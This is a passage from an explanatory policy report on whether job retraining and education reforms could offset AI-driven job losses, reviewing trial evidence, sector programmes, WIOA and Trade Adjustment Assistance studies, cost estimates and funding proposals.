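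Colleges might provide some of the practice. Zhang (2026), in *The Broken Job Ladder*, models firms that used to train juniors at no extra cost, because the routine work juniors did was worth their wages. Once AI does that work more cheaply, a firm that hires a junior is paying extra for training. Firms then hire too few juniors, partly because rivals can poach the people they train and partly because managers care too much about short-term results. Zhang proposes that universities run short residencies in which students do useful work for a firm while learning to exercise judgment. The argument is theoretical, and universities would still have to find tasks that students can do well enough for firms to want the work.

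### Reforms that would be worth making anyway

Rachel Lipson argues that governments should improve the route from education to work without waiting to learn how much AI has contributed to young people's difficulties. If AI's effect turns out to be small, Lipson writes, "we have spent modestly on reforms worth making anyway". If it is large, waiting could do lasting harm, because people who start work in a bad job market often earn less for years, and graduates from poorer backgrounds suffer the most.

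According to Work Shift, Lipson recommends more apprenticeships, citing France as an example. Lipson thinks the United States would probably need a new federal law to expand them, though some states are already experimenting with apprenticeships in nursing and teaching that others could copy. Lipson also wants states to pay employers to work with community colleges. Companies often find such partnerships difficult, but a college department that works closely with a major local employer tends to improve everything it teaches.

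Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, thinks acting now is justified without knowing whether AI will remove jobs, change them or create new ones. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* is more cautious and favours targeted measures over sweeping ones, because AI will affect some workers much more than others.

Lipson acknowledges that a government may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, and that skills for a particular job can become obsolete. Judging by the French figures, "modestly" also seems to describe only some of the proposals. Better guidance for community college students is cheap and would be useful in any economy, but a programme of 5 million apprentices would be a very large commitment, and much harder to justify if AI turned out to matter little.

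Lipson also accepts that training alone cannot make up for a fall in entry-level hiring. Sperling and Waldman propose addressing that problem by expanding national service, so that young people can get work experience when private employers are not hiring them.

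## How well does retraining adults work?

The high school movement never tried to retrain adults, but governments will have to do so on a large scale if AI takes jobs from people in mid-career.

### What the randomised trials found

American researchers have tested job training for about fifty years, often by offering places to some applicants at random and comparing them with the rest. In August 2026 Anthropic published *An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining*, by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the company. They combined 56 of these American trials and also looked at European experiments. On average, offering someone a training place raises employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000.

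Offering training places to 100 people costs about $1.3 million, and two or three more of them end up in work. Roodman and Massenkoff calculate that the government gets back more than half of this through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and that the programmes roughly break even overall. That is a decent result for an ordinary public programme but a poor defence against mass job losses. If a million people lost their jobs and all were offered training, only 20,000 to 30,000 more would be working. The review concludes, in a passage quoted by Work Shift, that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate".

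The effects also seem to fade. *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's machine-written summary of the review, gives an employment gain of 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five.

Anthropic, whose model Claude extracted the results from the studies, sells AI that might put people out of work. The company could benefit from a finding that retraining solves the problem, but the review mostly finds the opposite. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), an older review with a different scope, came to a similar figure. It covers 40 programmes for unemployed workers and finds that they raised the chance of getting a job by 2.6 percentage points.

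However, nobody has run a comparable set of trials on accountants or lawyers in their forties, who are among the people AI might displace. Most people in the existing trials were young or poor, and they trained for about six months to become nursing aides, welders or IT support technicians. Roodman and Massenkoff also left out apprenticeships and community colleges, some of which have better results.

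Large national programmes have not done better than small ones. Job Corps, which began in 1964, gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 several months of education and training, usually at a residential centre. In a randomised trial in the 1990s, participants earned about 12 per cent more by the fourth year, but tax records later showed that the gain lasted only for the older participants. Work Shift reports that Roodman and Massenkoff count Job Corps as having essentially no impact.

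Congress has also been slow to find out whether its programmes work. Its 1998 overhaul of federal job training required an evaluation by 2005. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Federal Job Training Fails Again*, officials did not award the contract for a randomised trial until George W. Bush was about to leave office, and the 30-month findings were not due until 2017. The 15-month results came too soon to judge the programmes, since people earn little while they train and many had only recently finished. Heritage, a conservative think tank, nonetheless treats them as proof of failure.

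### How sector programmes work

A small group of programmes has done several times better than the average. Sector programmes train people for jobs in one growing industry, together with employers who want to fill those jobs. They usually work like this:

1. Staff look for an occupation that local firms struggle to fill and that pays fairly well without a degree. They ask the firms what a new recruit needs to know.
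2. They screen applicants, often with tests and interviews, for people who are likely to finish the course and whom the firms would hire.
3. Trainees learn the technical skills, in many cases for a certificate that the whole industry accepts. They also practise job interviews and learn how to behave in an office or a hospital.
4. Staff help with problems that would otherwise make people drop out, such as childcare or the cost of travel.
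5. They introduce graduates to employers and often keep in touch after they start work. When the firms' needs change, staff change the course.

Year Up gives young adults about six months of full-time classes in subjects such as IT and finance, followed by a six-month internship. Per Scholas, which started in the Bronx, teaches IT support in about 15 weeks. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, helps people through community college courses that can take two years or more, mostly in health care, and provides a counsellor and money for expenses. All three select applicants carefully and pay close attention to what employers want, but they have little else in common.

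Randomised trials found that Year Up raised earnings by $7,000 to $8,000 a year for at least five years, and that Per Scholas raised them by about a quarter in the second year. In Project QUEST's trial, people who had a place earned about $5,000 a year more than the control group nine years later. Work Shift reports that the best programmes in Roodman and Massenkoff's review raised earnings by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. According to The Stochastic Parrot, sector programmes add about $60,000 to a person's lifetime earnings on average, after discounting future earnings, compared with about $14,000 for ordinary training.

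Lawrence Katz and three co-authors found that such programmes raise earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid occupations and industries, and less by getting more people into work. For example, someone who would otherwise have worked in a shop might get a job on an IT help desk.

The What Works Clearinghouse, which rates research for the US Department of Education, was less impressed. It found only one or two positive effects each for Project QUEST and Year Up, and zero or negative effects on most other measures. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* replies that the Clearinghouse left out several newer reports with better long-term results, and that its rules for judging studies can be arbitrary. The reply is fairly convincing on earnings, which matter most here and have now been tracked for many years.

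### Why copies often fail

Governments have tried to copy successful training programmes before. In the late 1980s, researchers tested 13 programmes for young people who had left school early, and only the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, produced large gains in earnings. The federal government then paid for copies elsewhere. A second trial found no lasting gains across the new sites, several of which had not followed the original model closely.

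Part of the original success may have been luck. If researchers test 13 programmes and pick the best, they will tend to pick one that had unusually good trainees or an unusually good local economy as well as a good method. The results of the next trial will usually be worse, even if it copies the programme perfectly.

Results also differ a great deal between providers that follow the same plan. The Per Scholas result comes from a trial called WorkAdvance, in which four organisations used the same model of sector training. Another of the four, also in New York, had no detectable effect on earnings. Roodman and Massenkoff say it can take years to build relationships with employers and to get good at tracking local demand for skills, according to Work Shift. Even if a new organisation copies the timetable, employers have no reason yet to trust its graduates. AEI's *Expanding Economic Opportunities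 Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* introduces several reports on how to expand the programmes. It calls for funding from charities, employers and the federal government, rules to keep new sites close to the original model, and enough time to analyse the results.

Screening is a harder problem for mass retraining. Per Scholas and three other programmes accept about one applicant in five, according to The Stochastic Parrot. Researchers assign places at random among those who pass the screening, so it does not bias the trial results, but the results apply only to people who pass. If one applicant in five gains $5,000 to $10,000 a year and the others gain nothing, the average gain across all applicants is $1,000 to $2,000 a year, not much more than an ordinary programme achieves for each person it offers a place. The high schools could admit nearly everyone because they did not have to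 persuade an employer to hire each graduate.

A programme that grew tenfold might also run out of vacancies, since even in a large city, firms need only so many new IT technicians each year. AI makes this worse because it can now often answer the questions that make up much of IT support work. The main trials of these programmes enrolled people well before ChatGPT. The staff of a good sector programme would presumably notice falling demand and start training people for another occupation. That ability to adapt is one of the best arguments for this kind of training, but the staff would then need to find employers in the new field.

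Roodman and Massenkoff still think sector programmes could help in a crisis. They propose that governments and other funders choose a leading programme now, expand it rapidly for a specific group of workers and measure what happens. This would at least show whether the good results hold at a larger scale. They also warn that these programmes are not meant for skilled professionals, who might need years of retraining to regain their former incomes.

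### Larger gains for workers from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) reports much more hopeful results. It uses federal records of training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main US law that funds retraining, and the law it replaced. Among people who had worked in occupations highly exposed to AI, those who trained before 2020 later earned about $1,000 a quarter more than similar people who did not. By 2022–2024 the difference was about $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year, twelve times the average in the randomised trials.

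Hyman and colleagues describe their method in an earlier version of the paper, from August 2025. They matched trainees, over about 108,000 periods of training, with similar people who had received only help looking for work. Each match had come to the public employment service in the same year as the trainee, from an occupation with similar exposure to AI. The researchers then compared each person's earnings in the three quarters before entering the programme with those in the three quarters after leaving it. The courses ranged from nursing degrees to classes in Microsoft Office and Python programming.

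Much of the difference from the trials comes from who is in the comparison. A trial counts everyone who received an offer, including people who never turned up, and some of its control group find training elsewhere. The effect on a person who trains because of the offer is therefore larger than the effect of the offer:

effect per extra trainee = effect per offer ÷ (share of people offered a place who train − share of the control group who train)

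Hyman and colleagues count only people who both trained and had earnings in all six quarters. They did this to study pay separately from whether people found work, but it leaves out anyone who finished a course and remained unemployed. The table uses invented shares to show roughly how much these two differences could matter. It assumes that 70 per cent of trainees have jobs afterwards, that training does not change this share, and that 75 per cent of people offered a place train, compared with 35 per cent of the control group.

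| Gain in earnings | Before 2020 | 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Per trainee with a job, each quarter | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Per trainee with a job, each year | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Per trainee, with or without a job | $2,800 | $8,400 |
| Per person offered a place | $1,120 | $3,360 |

On these assumptions, the gain before 2020 is close to the trial average, and the gain in 2022–2024 is still more than three times as large. Earnings in the August 2025 version are in 2010 dollars. If the later figures are too, the gains are larger in today's money. The low starting figure applies only to people from exposed occupations. People from less exposed ones gained a lot throughout the period, which the adjustments in the table would not fully explain.

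Selection probably explains some of what is left. A caseworker has to approve each person for training. Hyman and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison fairer, because who trains then depends partly on which caseworker a person happens to see. But caseworkers may choose people they expect to succeed, and someone who asks for six months of classes may be more determined than someone who wants only a list of vacancies. Matching people on earlier jobs and earnings cannot remove that difference the way a randomized trial would.

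The timing of the measurements also tends to raise the larger figure. Hyman and colleagues start measuring after people leave the programme, so they do not count wages lost during the course, and they stop after three quarters, before gains have had much time to fade.

The state of the labour market is the explanation that matters most for AI. In the August 2025 version, the positive results came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate is especially useful when firms have to consider people they would normally pass over. But in a later version, they attribute the rise mainly to trainees moving into occupations less exposed to AI.

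In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2015) reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people and found some evidence that the programmes work better when jobs are scarce. If the opposite is true, as Hyman and colleagues suggest, retraining would work worst in a sudden wave of layoffs, when governments would rely on it most.

The August 2025 version also finds that, among people leaving exposed jobs, those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than those who trained for something more general. That is still a sizeable gain, and for 25 to 40 per cent of occupations, people who moved into more AI-intensive work earned more. Most of the data date from before employers had much chance to use generative AI, so the result may not hold for someone who trains as a programmer in 2026.

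### Do trainees leave work that machines can do?

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, used the same kind of federal records but reached the gloomier conclusion that WIOA programmes rarely moved people into work that was harder to automate. They examined 23 million completed periods in the programmes, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Among people with good enough records, 45 per cent went back to the same industry and 27 per cent to the same occupation.

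They scored each person on an index that runs from −1 to 1:

index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

They rescaled the three changes to make them comparable. A score of zero means the new job is no better or worse than the old one. The median score was 0.01, so the typical participant's new job was almost exactly as good as the old one. When the new job was better, higher pay was usually the reason.

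The conclusion applies more to WIOA as a whole than to retraining, because only about 5 per cent of the participants received any training. The rest had lighter help, such as career advice and job matching, which is unlikely to qualify a cashier to work as a nurse.

Jacobs and Canedy could calculate the full index for only about 1 per cent of the 23 million records, because most lack an occupation from before or after the programme. They weighted the usable records to resemble the rest, but they think the results are still too favourable because people who dropped out or found no job are missing.

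About three quarters of people who trained had higher pay afterwards. Jacobs and Canedy find that 39 per cent of trainees moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29 per cent to jobs with less routine manual work, compared with about 22 per cent of people without training. They call this a slight increase, though the gap between 22 and 39 per cent seems more than slight. Going by the formula and the average scores, however, the average trainee moved into slightly more routine manual work, because increases for some trainees outweighed decreases for others.

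The jobs trainees took help explain this. Before training, the most common occupation was customer service representative. Afterwards it was lorry driver, at 16 per cent, followed by registered nurse and licensed practical nurse, at about 5 per cent each. Driving a lorry is routine manual work by the usual measures, but a language model can do very little of it.

The two papers can disagree about the same person. If a customer service representative takes a driving course and earns more, Hyman and colleagues would count this as a successful move away from AI. Jacobs and Canedy would credit the higher pay but mark the person down for doing more routine manual work. Jacobs and Canedy chose to measure routine work because ordinary computers and machines were the main threat in the years they studied, and they say their index does not capture exposure to AI. A warehouse worker who moved into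 an office could score well on it and be more exposed to AI than before.

The two papers also study people in very different circumstances. The average trainee in Hyman and colleagues' sample earned about $40,000 a year before training, in 2010 dollars. Jacobs and Canedy's figures imply that the typical trainee in 2023 had earned about a quarter of that. Hyman and colleagues' sample leaves out many of the poorest workers and those with the least steady work because it requires earnings in every calendar quarter.

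Even the two studies' opposite trends may be compatible. Jacobs and Canedy find that the share of participants with a positive score fell from 65 per cent in 2020 to 48 per cent in 2023, while Hyman and colleagues find that the gain from training grew. Jacobs and Canedy's figure covers everyone in the programmes, very few of whom trained, and high inflation reduced the real value of their new pay. Hyman and colleagues compare trainees with people who got only job-search help, so the measured gain can grow because the people without training are doing worse, even if trainees are doing no better than before.

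They do disagree about the cause of the higher pay. Hyman and colleagues attribute it mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the increase would have happened anyway, because people tend to sign up for training after an unusually bad spell and would have recovered part of their earnings without it. Hyman and colleagues' matching should correct for some of this, and their comparison group makes theirs the better estimate of what training adds. But Jacobs and Canedy are right that people often return to work they know. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette (*AI took your job — can retraining help?*, 2025) that a fair number of trainees return to the same type of job.

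WIOA training is also cheap. Jacobs and Canedy report that about 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. The programmes in the randomised trials cost about five times as much. People with a voucher can choose from more than 75,000 courses, but there are no comparable figures on how well each one works. According to research by David Deming, about 40 per cent of voucher recipients end up in low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. Vouchers worth $2,500 are unlikely to raise earnings regularly by $12,000 a year.

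Age matters too. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 65 per cent of participants in their early twenties had a positive score, against 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 54 and 47 per cent of those aged 60 to 64. Young people's pay tends to rise anyway, so the programmes did not cause all of that gap. But older people also have fewer working years to recover the cost of a course. A gain of $1,000 a year would take thirteen years to cover the $13,000 cost of a place, even without counting the trainee's lost wages.

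Employer-led training looks best in these records as well. About 71 per cent of people in registered apprenticeships or in courses designed for a particular employer had a positive score, compared with 59 per cent in ordinary occupational courses. Jacobs and Canedy do not claim that the type of training caused the difference.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has already tried to compensate and retrain people who lost their jobs to a particular economic change. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 and expanded in 1974, helped workers whose jobs were lost to imports or moved abroad. It was more generous than ordinary job training. It paid for courses that could last two years or more, provided an income after unemployment benefits ran out, and helped with the costs of job searches and moving.

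Relatively few people used Trade Adjustment Assistance. A group of workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Labor Department, and investigators then decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the places that Chinese imports hit hardest between 1990 and 2007 and found that federal disability payments there rose more than thirty times as much as payments under the program. Many people who could not find new work evidently left the labour force without retraining.

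For those who did enrol, the results depend on the length of the follow-up and the choice of comparison group. An official evaluation published in 2012 found that participants earned less over the following four years than a matched group of unemployed people. Participants had spent much of that time in class, while the comparison group had been finding jobs.

Benjamin Hyman, who later led the WIOA study, found a better comparison by using differences among the department's investigators. Some approved petitions more readily than others, so whether a worker qualified depended partly on which investigator happened to get the case. Hyman found that workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income during training but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by then. This is the strongest evidence that long retraining can pay off financially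 for experienced workers who have lost their jobs. An evaluation that stopped after two or three years would have missed most of the gain.

The same delay appears when unemployed people choose their own courses. Leung and Pei (2023) compared unemployed workers in Ohio who enrolled in college with similar workers who did not. The students earned less for the first two years and about 6 per cent more after three to four years. The gains went mainly to people who changed industry, especially those who moved into health care.

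Income support makes this kind of wait possible for someone with a mortgage. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff think the main attraction of Trade Adjustment Assistance is that it gives workers time to recover, which can stop a job loss from turning into something worse. They also say the evidence for the programme is limited.

Some older workers did better by skipping training and taking a subsidised job at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance to people aged 50 and over who did this. It covered up to half the difference between the old and new wages, with a limit of $10,000 over two years. Research by Hyman and two other economists, cited by Jacobs and Canedy, found that the insurance got people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings over the long run.

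Roodman and Massenkoff think similar help is worth considering for people who can show that they lost their jobs because of AI. That would be hard to show, because an employer that cuts staff after buying AI software may have had several reasons. Trade is easier to trace, since imports are recorded at customs and a factory's move to Mexico is visible. A simpler rule would offer the same support to anyone who loses a long-held job for any reason. Neither rule would help young people who were never hired.

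## What would a comparable investment cost, who would pay, and could it come in time?

Offering training to ten million adults, about 6 per cent of the American workforce, would cost $130 billion. This assumes a cost of $13,000 each, the average in Anthropic's review of retraining trials. At the average gain of $1,000 a year, their combined earnings would rise by about $10 billion a year. Based on the same review, the government would eventually recover more than half of its money, but it would have to pay the full $130 billion first.

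### Adding the lost wages

The $130 billion leaves out the pay that people give up while they train. The courses in the trials took about six months. Someone who earns $40,000 a year and leaves work to train for that long loses $20,000, which is more than the course costs. Someone who has been laid off and would have spent those months looking for work loses nothing. The total for ten million people therefore depends on how much they would otherwise have worked:

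| Share of the six months they would have worked | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses | $130 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| Lost wages | $0 | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Total | $130 billion | $230 billion | $330 billion |
| Years of extra pay needed to cover it | 13 | 23 | 33 |

Few people in mid-career have 33 working years left, and the gains in the trials seem to fade well before that many years have passed. On these figures, it makes little sense to pull people out of steady jobs for an average course in case AI replaces them later. Training is cheapest in a slump, when trainees give up the least in earnings, but it is unclear whether it also works better then.

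Many people could not afford to train without some income. Paying each trainee half of a $40,000 salary for six months would add $100 billion to the government's bill. It would not add to the country's total cost, because the money would only move from taxpayers to trainees.

The quality of the training affects these calculations more than its price. If all ten million gained $5,000 a year, as people in the better sector programmes did, even the $330 billion in the last column would pay for itself in under seven years. But those programmes choose their trainees carefully, and nobody has achieved such gains for everyone who applies.

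### What the country spends now

Spread over five years, the courses alone would cost $26 billion a year. The table compares that with other spending:

| | Approximate cost per year |
|---|---|
| Federal training vouchers under WIOA | $0.5 billion |
| Pell grants for low-income students | $25 billion |
| Retraining ten million people over five years | $26 billion |
| Public high schools | $255 billion |
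| The growth in school spending from 1910 to 1925, scaled to today's economy | $560 billion |

The first two figures come from Julian Jacobs's *AI & the Retraining Challenge*. The high school figure assumes 15 million pupils at about $17,000 each, roughly the per-pupil average for all American public schools.

The last row comes closest to a literal "comparable investment". Public spending on schools rose by at least 1.8 per cent of income between 1910 and 1925. The same share of today's economy, which is about $31 trillion, is roughly $560 billion, enough to pay for the ten-million-person programme four times over every year. The historical increase also covered elementary schools, longer school years and better-paid teachers, so it overstates what the high schools alone cost. Even so, the retraining plans now under discussion are much smaller, relative to the economy, than what American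 towns took on a century ago.

A new stage of schooling for the young would come closer to that scale. About four million Americans turn 18 each year. If half of them stayed in education two years longer than they do now, colleges would have four million more students at any time. At the high schools' cost per pupil, teaching them would cost $68 billion a year. The students would also give up as much as $120 billion a year in wages, at $30,000 each.

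Other rich countries already spend far more on helping unemployed adults. Before the pandemic, according to the OECD, the United States spent about 0.1 per cent of GDP on training, job-search help and subsidised jobs for the unemployed. The average member country spent about 0.5 per cent, and Denmark well over 1 per cent. Matching the average would cost the United States around $124 billion more a year, nearly enough to pay for all ten million training places in the first year. But other countries spend much of this money on things other than training, and a bigger budget does not guarantee better results.

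### How long it would take

Schools change the workforce slowly. If people work for forty years, each year's school leavers make up about a fortieth of it. Even if a perfect new system opened tomorrow and every young person went through it, it would reach only a quarter of workers in ten years. A real system also needs time to start:

share of the workforce reached = (years since the decision − years of delay) / 40

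If a state takes three years to design courses and hire teachers, and students then study for two, the first graduates finish five years after the decision. Ten years after the decision, the reform has reached five of the 40 yearly cohorts in the workforce, or one worker in eight.

The high schools were slower still, because only some young people enrolled. If the graduation rate rose steadily from 9 to 51 per cent over thirty years, the average for those thirty age groups was 30 per cent. Adding ten older groups at 9 per cent means that about a quarter of the 1940 workforce had finished high school. The 1940 census recorded almost the same share among people aged 25 and over, even though people usually exaggerate their schooling.

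The high schools could work slowly because employers kept wanting their graduates. Even a perfect school system with no delay would reach 7.5 per cent of the workforce in the three years covered by Carson Block's forecast for AI. If AI removes jobs that quickly, nearly everyone affected will already have left school, and only programmes for adults could help them in time.

But the need for speed doesn't justify neglecting the young. If AI keeps closing off first jobs while experienced workers stay employed, school and college leavers need help most, even though they are a small part of the workforce.

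Adult training would also be slow to expand. The government now gives out about 200,000 training vouchers a year. At that rate, reaching ten million people would take fifty years. The first large federal retraining programme, enacted in 1962, trained 1.9 million people in a decade, according to Jacobs. Training two million people a year would mean roughly matching that programme's ten-year total every year.

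With six-month courses, one million of those people would be in class at any time. If each instructor taught twenty, the programme would need 50,000 instructors, many with recent experience in the trades they taught. It would also need employers willing to hire the graduates. A government that waited for mass unemployment before starting would have no time to build contacts with instructors and employers, and would probably have to rely on ordinary classroom courses.

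### Why the old bargain is harder to repeat

Farm towns that voted for high schools taxed their own land to teach children the voters knew, though on the Great Plains many of those children later moved away. A retraining programme in response to AI would mostly serve adults, who can move to another state as soon as they qualify. If Ohio pays to retrain a bookkeeper who then takes a nursing job in Texas, Texas gets the nurse and the tax revenue.

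This gives each state a reason to spend too little. Federal funding avoids the problem because the nurse pays federal tax in either state. It can also go to the places AI harms most, where local tax revenue would be falling just as it was needed.

Federal taxpayers know much less about what they are buying, though. Iowa's voters could visit the school and knew who taught there. WIOA vouchers pay for courses from about 7,000 providers, according to Jacobs, with no comparable results to judge them by. A federal grant may also replace money that states and employers would have spent anyway, as happened when states gave grants to city schools after the First World War.

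The trainees would gain most directly from such a programme. Employers would gain too, especially those that hired trained people without having paid for any training, and so would the colleges that sold the courses. Several groups might object to paying:

- Lorry drivers and shop workers might resent paying to retrain accountants who used to earn twice as much as they did. A programme limited to the poor would avoid this, but would exclude many of the people AI threatens.
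- People who have spent years repaying their own college loans might ask why others should train for nothing.
- Firms that use little AI would have a fair complaint against a general payroll tax.
- Anyone who has read the trial results could reasonably prefer to give people the money.

The general idea nonetheless has a lot of support. A Milken Institute–Harris Poll found that strong majorities of business leaders and workers favour policies such as government-funded training at community colleges, Work Shift reported in May 2026. Eighty per cent of workers said the government needed to start programmes now. But it is easier to support a programme than the tax that pays for it, and supporters of the high school movement had to win votes on both.

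AI companies are an obvious group to tax. According to Work Shift, Anthropic's cofounders have called for the federal government to tax their company and other AI labs to help pay for job training. The company was then on course for $50 billion of revenue in 2026. A 1 per cent levy on that revenue would raise $500 million, as much as the government now spends on training vouchers. But raising $26 billion a year from Anthropic alone would take more than half its revenue, so the tax would have to cover many other firms.

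AI might also reduce revenue from the taxes governments already rely on. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) points out that the United States taxes income from work much more heavily than income from capital. If AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, the government will collect a smaller share of the economy just as more people need help. School districts during the high school movement were less exposed to this problem because they taxed land.

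### Accounts and other American proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework that sorts its proposals by how high unemployment rises. At around 5 per cent, Anthropic wants the government to fund sector programmes, insure the wages of people forced into worse-paid jobs, and give tax credits to firms that move staff into new roles when they adopt AI. At around 10 per cent, it would add subsidised retraining and longer income support for workers in the industries AI hits hardest. If unemployment passes its historical peaks, most of the effort would go into replacing lost income.

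Anthropic gives no cost for any of the training. It accepts that retraining may fail to restore full employment if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy. If jobs disappeared faster than the economy could adapt, it would support government rules to slow the losses, as long as the rules applied to every firm. The framework lists taxes on AI use, capital gains and consumption as possible ways to raise money in the most extreme case, but does not yet recommend any.

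One of its main proposals is a capital account for every American. The account could hold shares in AI companies, and people could use it for retraining, moving house or gaining a certificate. The government already puts $1,000 into an account for each child born between 2025 and 2028. If that grew by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would be worth about $2,400 when the child turned 18. A 45-year-old bookkeeper has no such account, and Anthropic acknowledges that the proposed accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term.

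*Learning and Working in the Age of AI* proposes something closer to a training budget, in the form of skills savings accounts that workers would keep when they change jobs. Employers, workers, governments and charities would all pay in. The paper comes from BPC Action, the lobbying arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. It does not give amounts, but $500 a year for each of about 160 million American workers would come to $80 billion a year. At that rate, a worker would need 26 years to save for a $13,000 course.

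Individual accounts are an inefficient way to prepare for something that may happen to only a few people. If ten million of the 160 million workers need retraining, most of the money will sit in the accounts of people who don't. A common insurance fund could pay for all ten million places with a single contribution of about $810 per worker. People can use individual accounts before they lose a job and without an official approving the course, but a common fund is a much cheaper way to deal with a sudden shock.

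### Money already committed

The largest new American effort, RAISE US, is private. Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched it in June 2026 to help workers adapt to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that it started with more than $500 million and would work mainly with states and large employers, and less with the federal government. Allen (2026) reported in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* that commitments had passed $735 million by 29 October, with new money from Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart. The goal is $1 billion over several years.

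At $13,000 per training place, $735 million would pay for about 57,000 places and $1 billion for about 77,000. That is not enough to retrain a large part of the workforce, and RAISE US plans instead to test ideas and recommend the ones that work to governments and companies. In Maryland, it will pilot incentives for firms to retrain and redeploy their staff, a competitive fund for new ways of changing careers, and help for displaced workers who want to start businesses, according to the Maryland Governor's Office. It is also putting $1 million into a partnership on state AI policy, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*.

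A pilot that began in the second half of 2026 cannot yet show whether its trainees earn more. The group is well connected, which may help it spread what it learns, but some of its donors sell the technology it is responding to. According to Work Shift, the group's advisers include Rachel Lipson, who argues for acting before the evidence on AI is clear.

Federal action has been modest. In May 2026 the Trump administration was not spending new money on workforce systems and expected AI to create more jobs than it removed, according to Work Shift. The Labor Department had recently started a $15 million grant programme to help states link data on training to data on jobs. To widen access to AI tools and training, the department and the National Science Foundation also propose to spend up to $224 million on as many as 56 state and territory hubs, or about $4 million each, according to Digital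 Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative*.

The administration has also proposed merging WIOA's programmes into a single fund called "Make America Skilled Again". Jacobs writes that this could significantly cut funding and shift training from classroom courses to apprenticeships, though he expects Congress to change the plan a good deal. The new Pell grants for short courses will add some places, but the Congressional Budget Office expects them to support only about 100,000 students a year by 2034.

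### Singapore and England

Singapore has done more than most countries to pay for adult training. Since 2016, its SkillsFuture programme has given citizens aged 25 and over a S$500 credit for approved courses. In May 2024 the government added S$4,000 (about US$3,000) for those aged 40 and over. The government also pays most of the fees for many courses directly, so the credit buys more training than its face value suggests.

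Since 2025 Singapore has also covered part of the wages people lose while training. People aged 40 and over on approved full-time courses can receive half of their previous income, capped at S$3,000 a month, for up to 24 months over their lifetime. Most American programmes leave trainees to bear the loss of wages themselves.

About 260,000 of Singapore's roughly 3.6 million citizens used their SkillsFuture credit in 2024. This shows that many people will take courses if the government pays, but it doesn't measure whether they earn more afterwards. Open-ended credits also attract fraud. In 2017 a criminal group used fake companies and trainees to claim almost S$40 million from the programme.

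The United States has roughly 90 million workers aged 40 or over, so giving each of them $3,000 would cost up to $270 billion. Singapore is also a city with one government, which can approve and pay for courses and talk to the main employers without going through fifty states.

England's Lifelong Learning Entitlement will let people up to the age of 60 borrow the equivalent of four years of university fees, which is £38,140 at 2025–26 rates. They can spend it on a full degree or, in some subjects, on separate modules. The first courses are due to start in January 2027, so there are no results yet.

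Loans cost the government less than grants, and people repay them only when they earn enough. But a loan leaves the student with the risk that AI makes the new skill worthless, a risk that a public programme should be best at sharing. In an earlier English trial of loans for short university courses, only about 125 students enrolled. The courses may have been badly advertised or poorly chosen, but the trial gives little reason to expect many 45-year-olds to enrol in 2027.

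### Could AI make training faster or cheaper?

AI tutoring could reduce the cost of teaching or the time people need to learn, and for people who still have jobs, the time is worth more. Suppose teaching makes up half of the $13,000 cost per place and AI halves that share. Ten million places would then cost $32.5 billion less. If AI instead cut the courses from six months to four and a half, each trainee who would otherwise have been working would lose $5,000 less in wages, a total of $50 billion if that applied to all ten million.

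Most of the evidence concerns how much students learn in a fixed time. In a Nigerian trial, 124 early-career researchers spent 64 hours over eight weeks learning English, either with an AI system or in workshops with a teacher. The AI group did better immediately afterwards and three months later, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education* (2026). Teaching this way should cost less per student, since extra students need few extra teachers. But both groups studied for the same time, so the trial does not show that AI can shorten a course.

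AI tutors have also matched human ones in some short comparisons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) tested an AI mathematics tutor with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who used it did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Expert tutors checked every message before the AI sent it and approved about three quarters with almost no changes, so the trial still needed human tutors but reduced their work. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. The human tutors cost $75 an hour, so the savings from using AI could be large.

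Results across the whole field are less encouraging. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford searched 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, Education Week reported in November 2026. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Some tutoring tools improved test scores, while others did no better than ordinary textbooks or online exercises.

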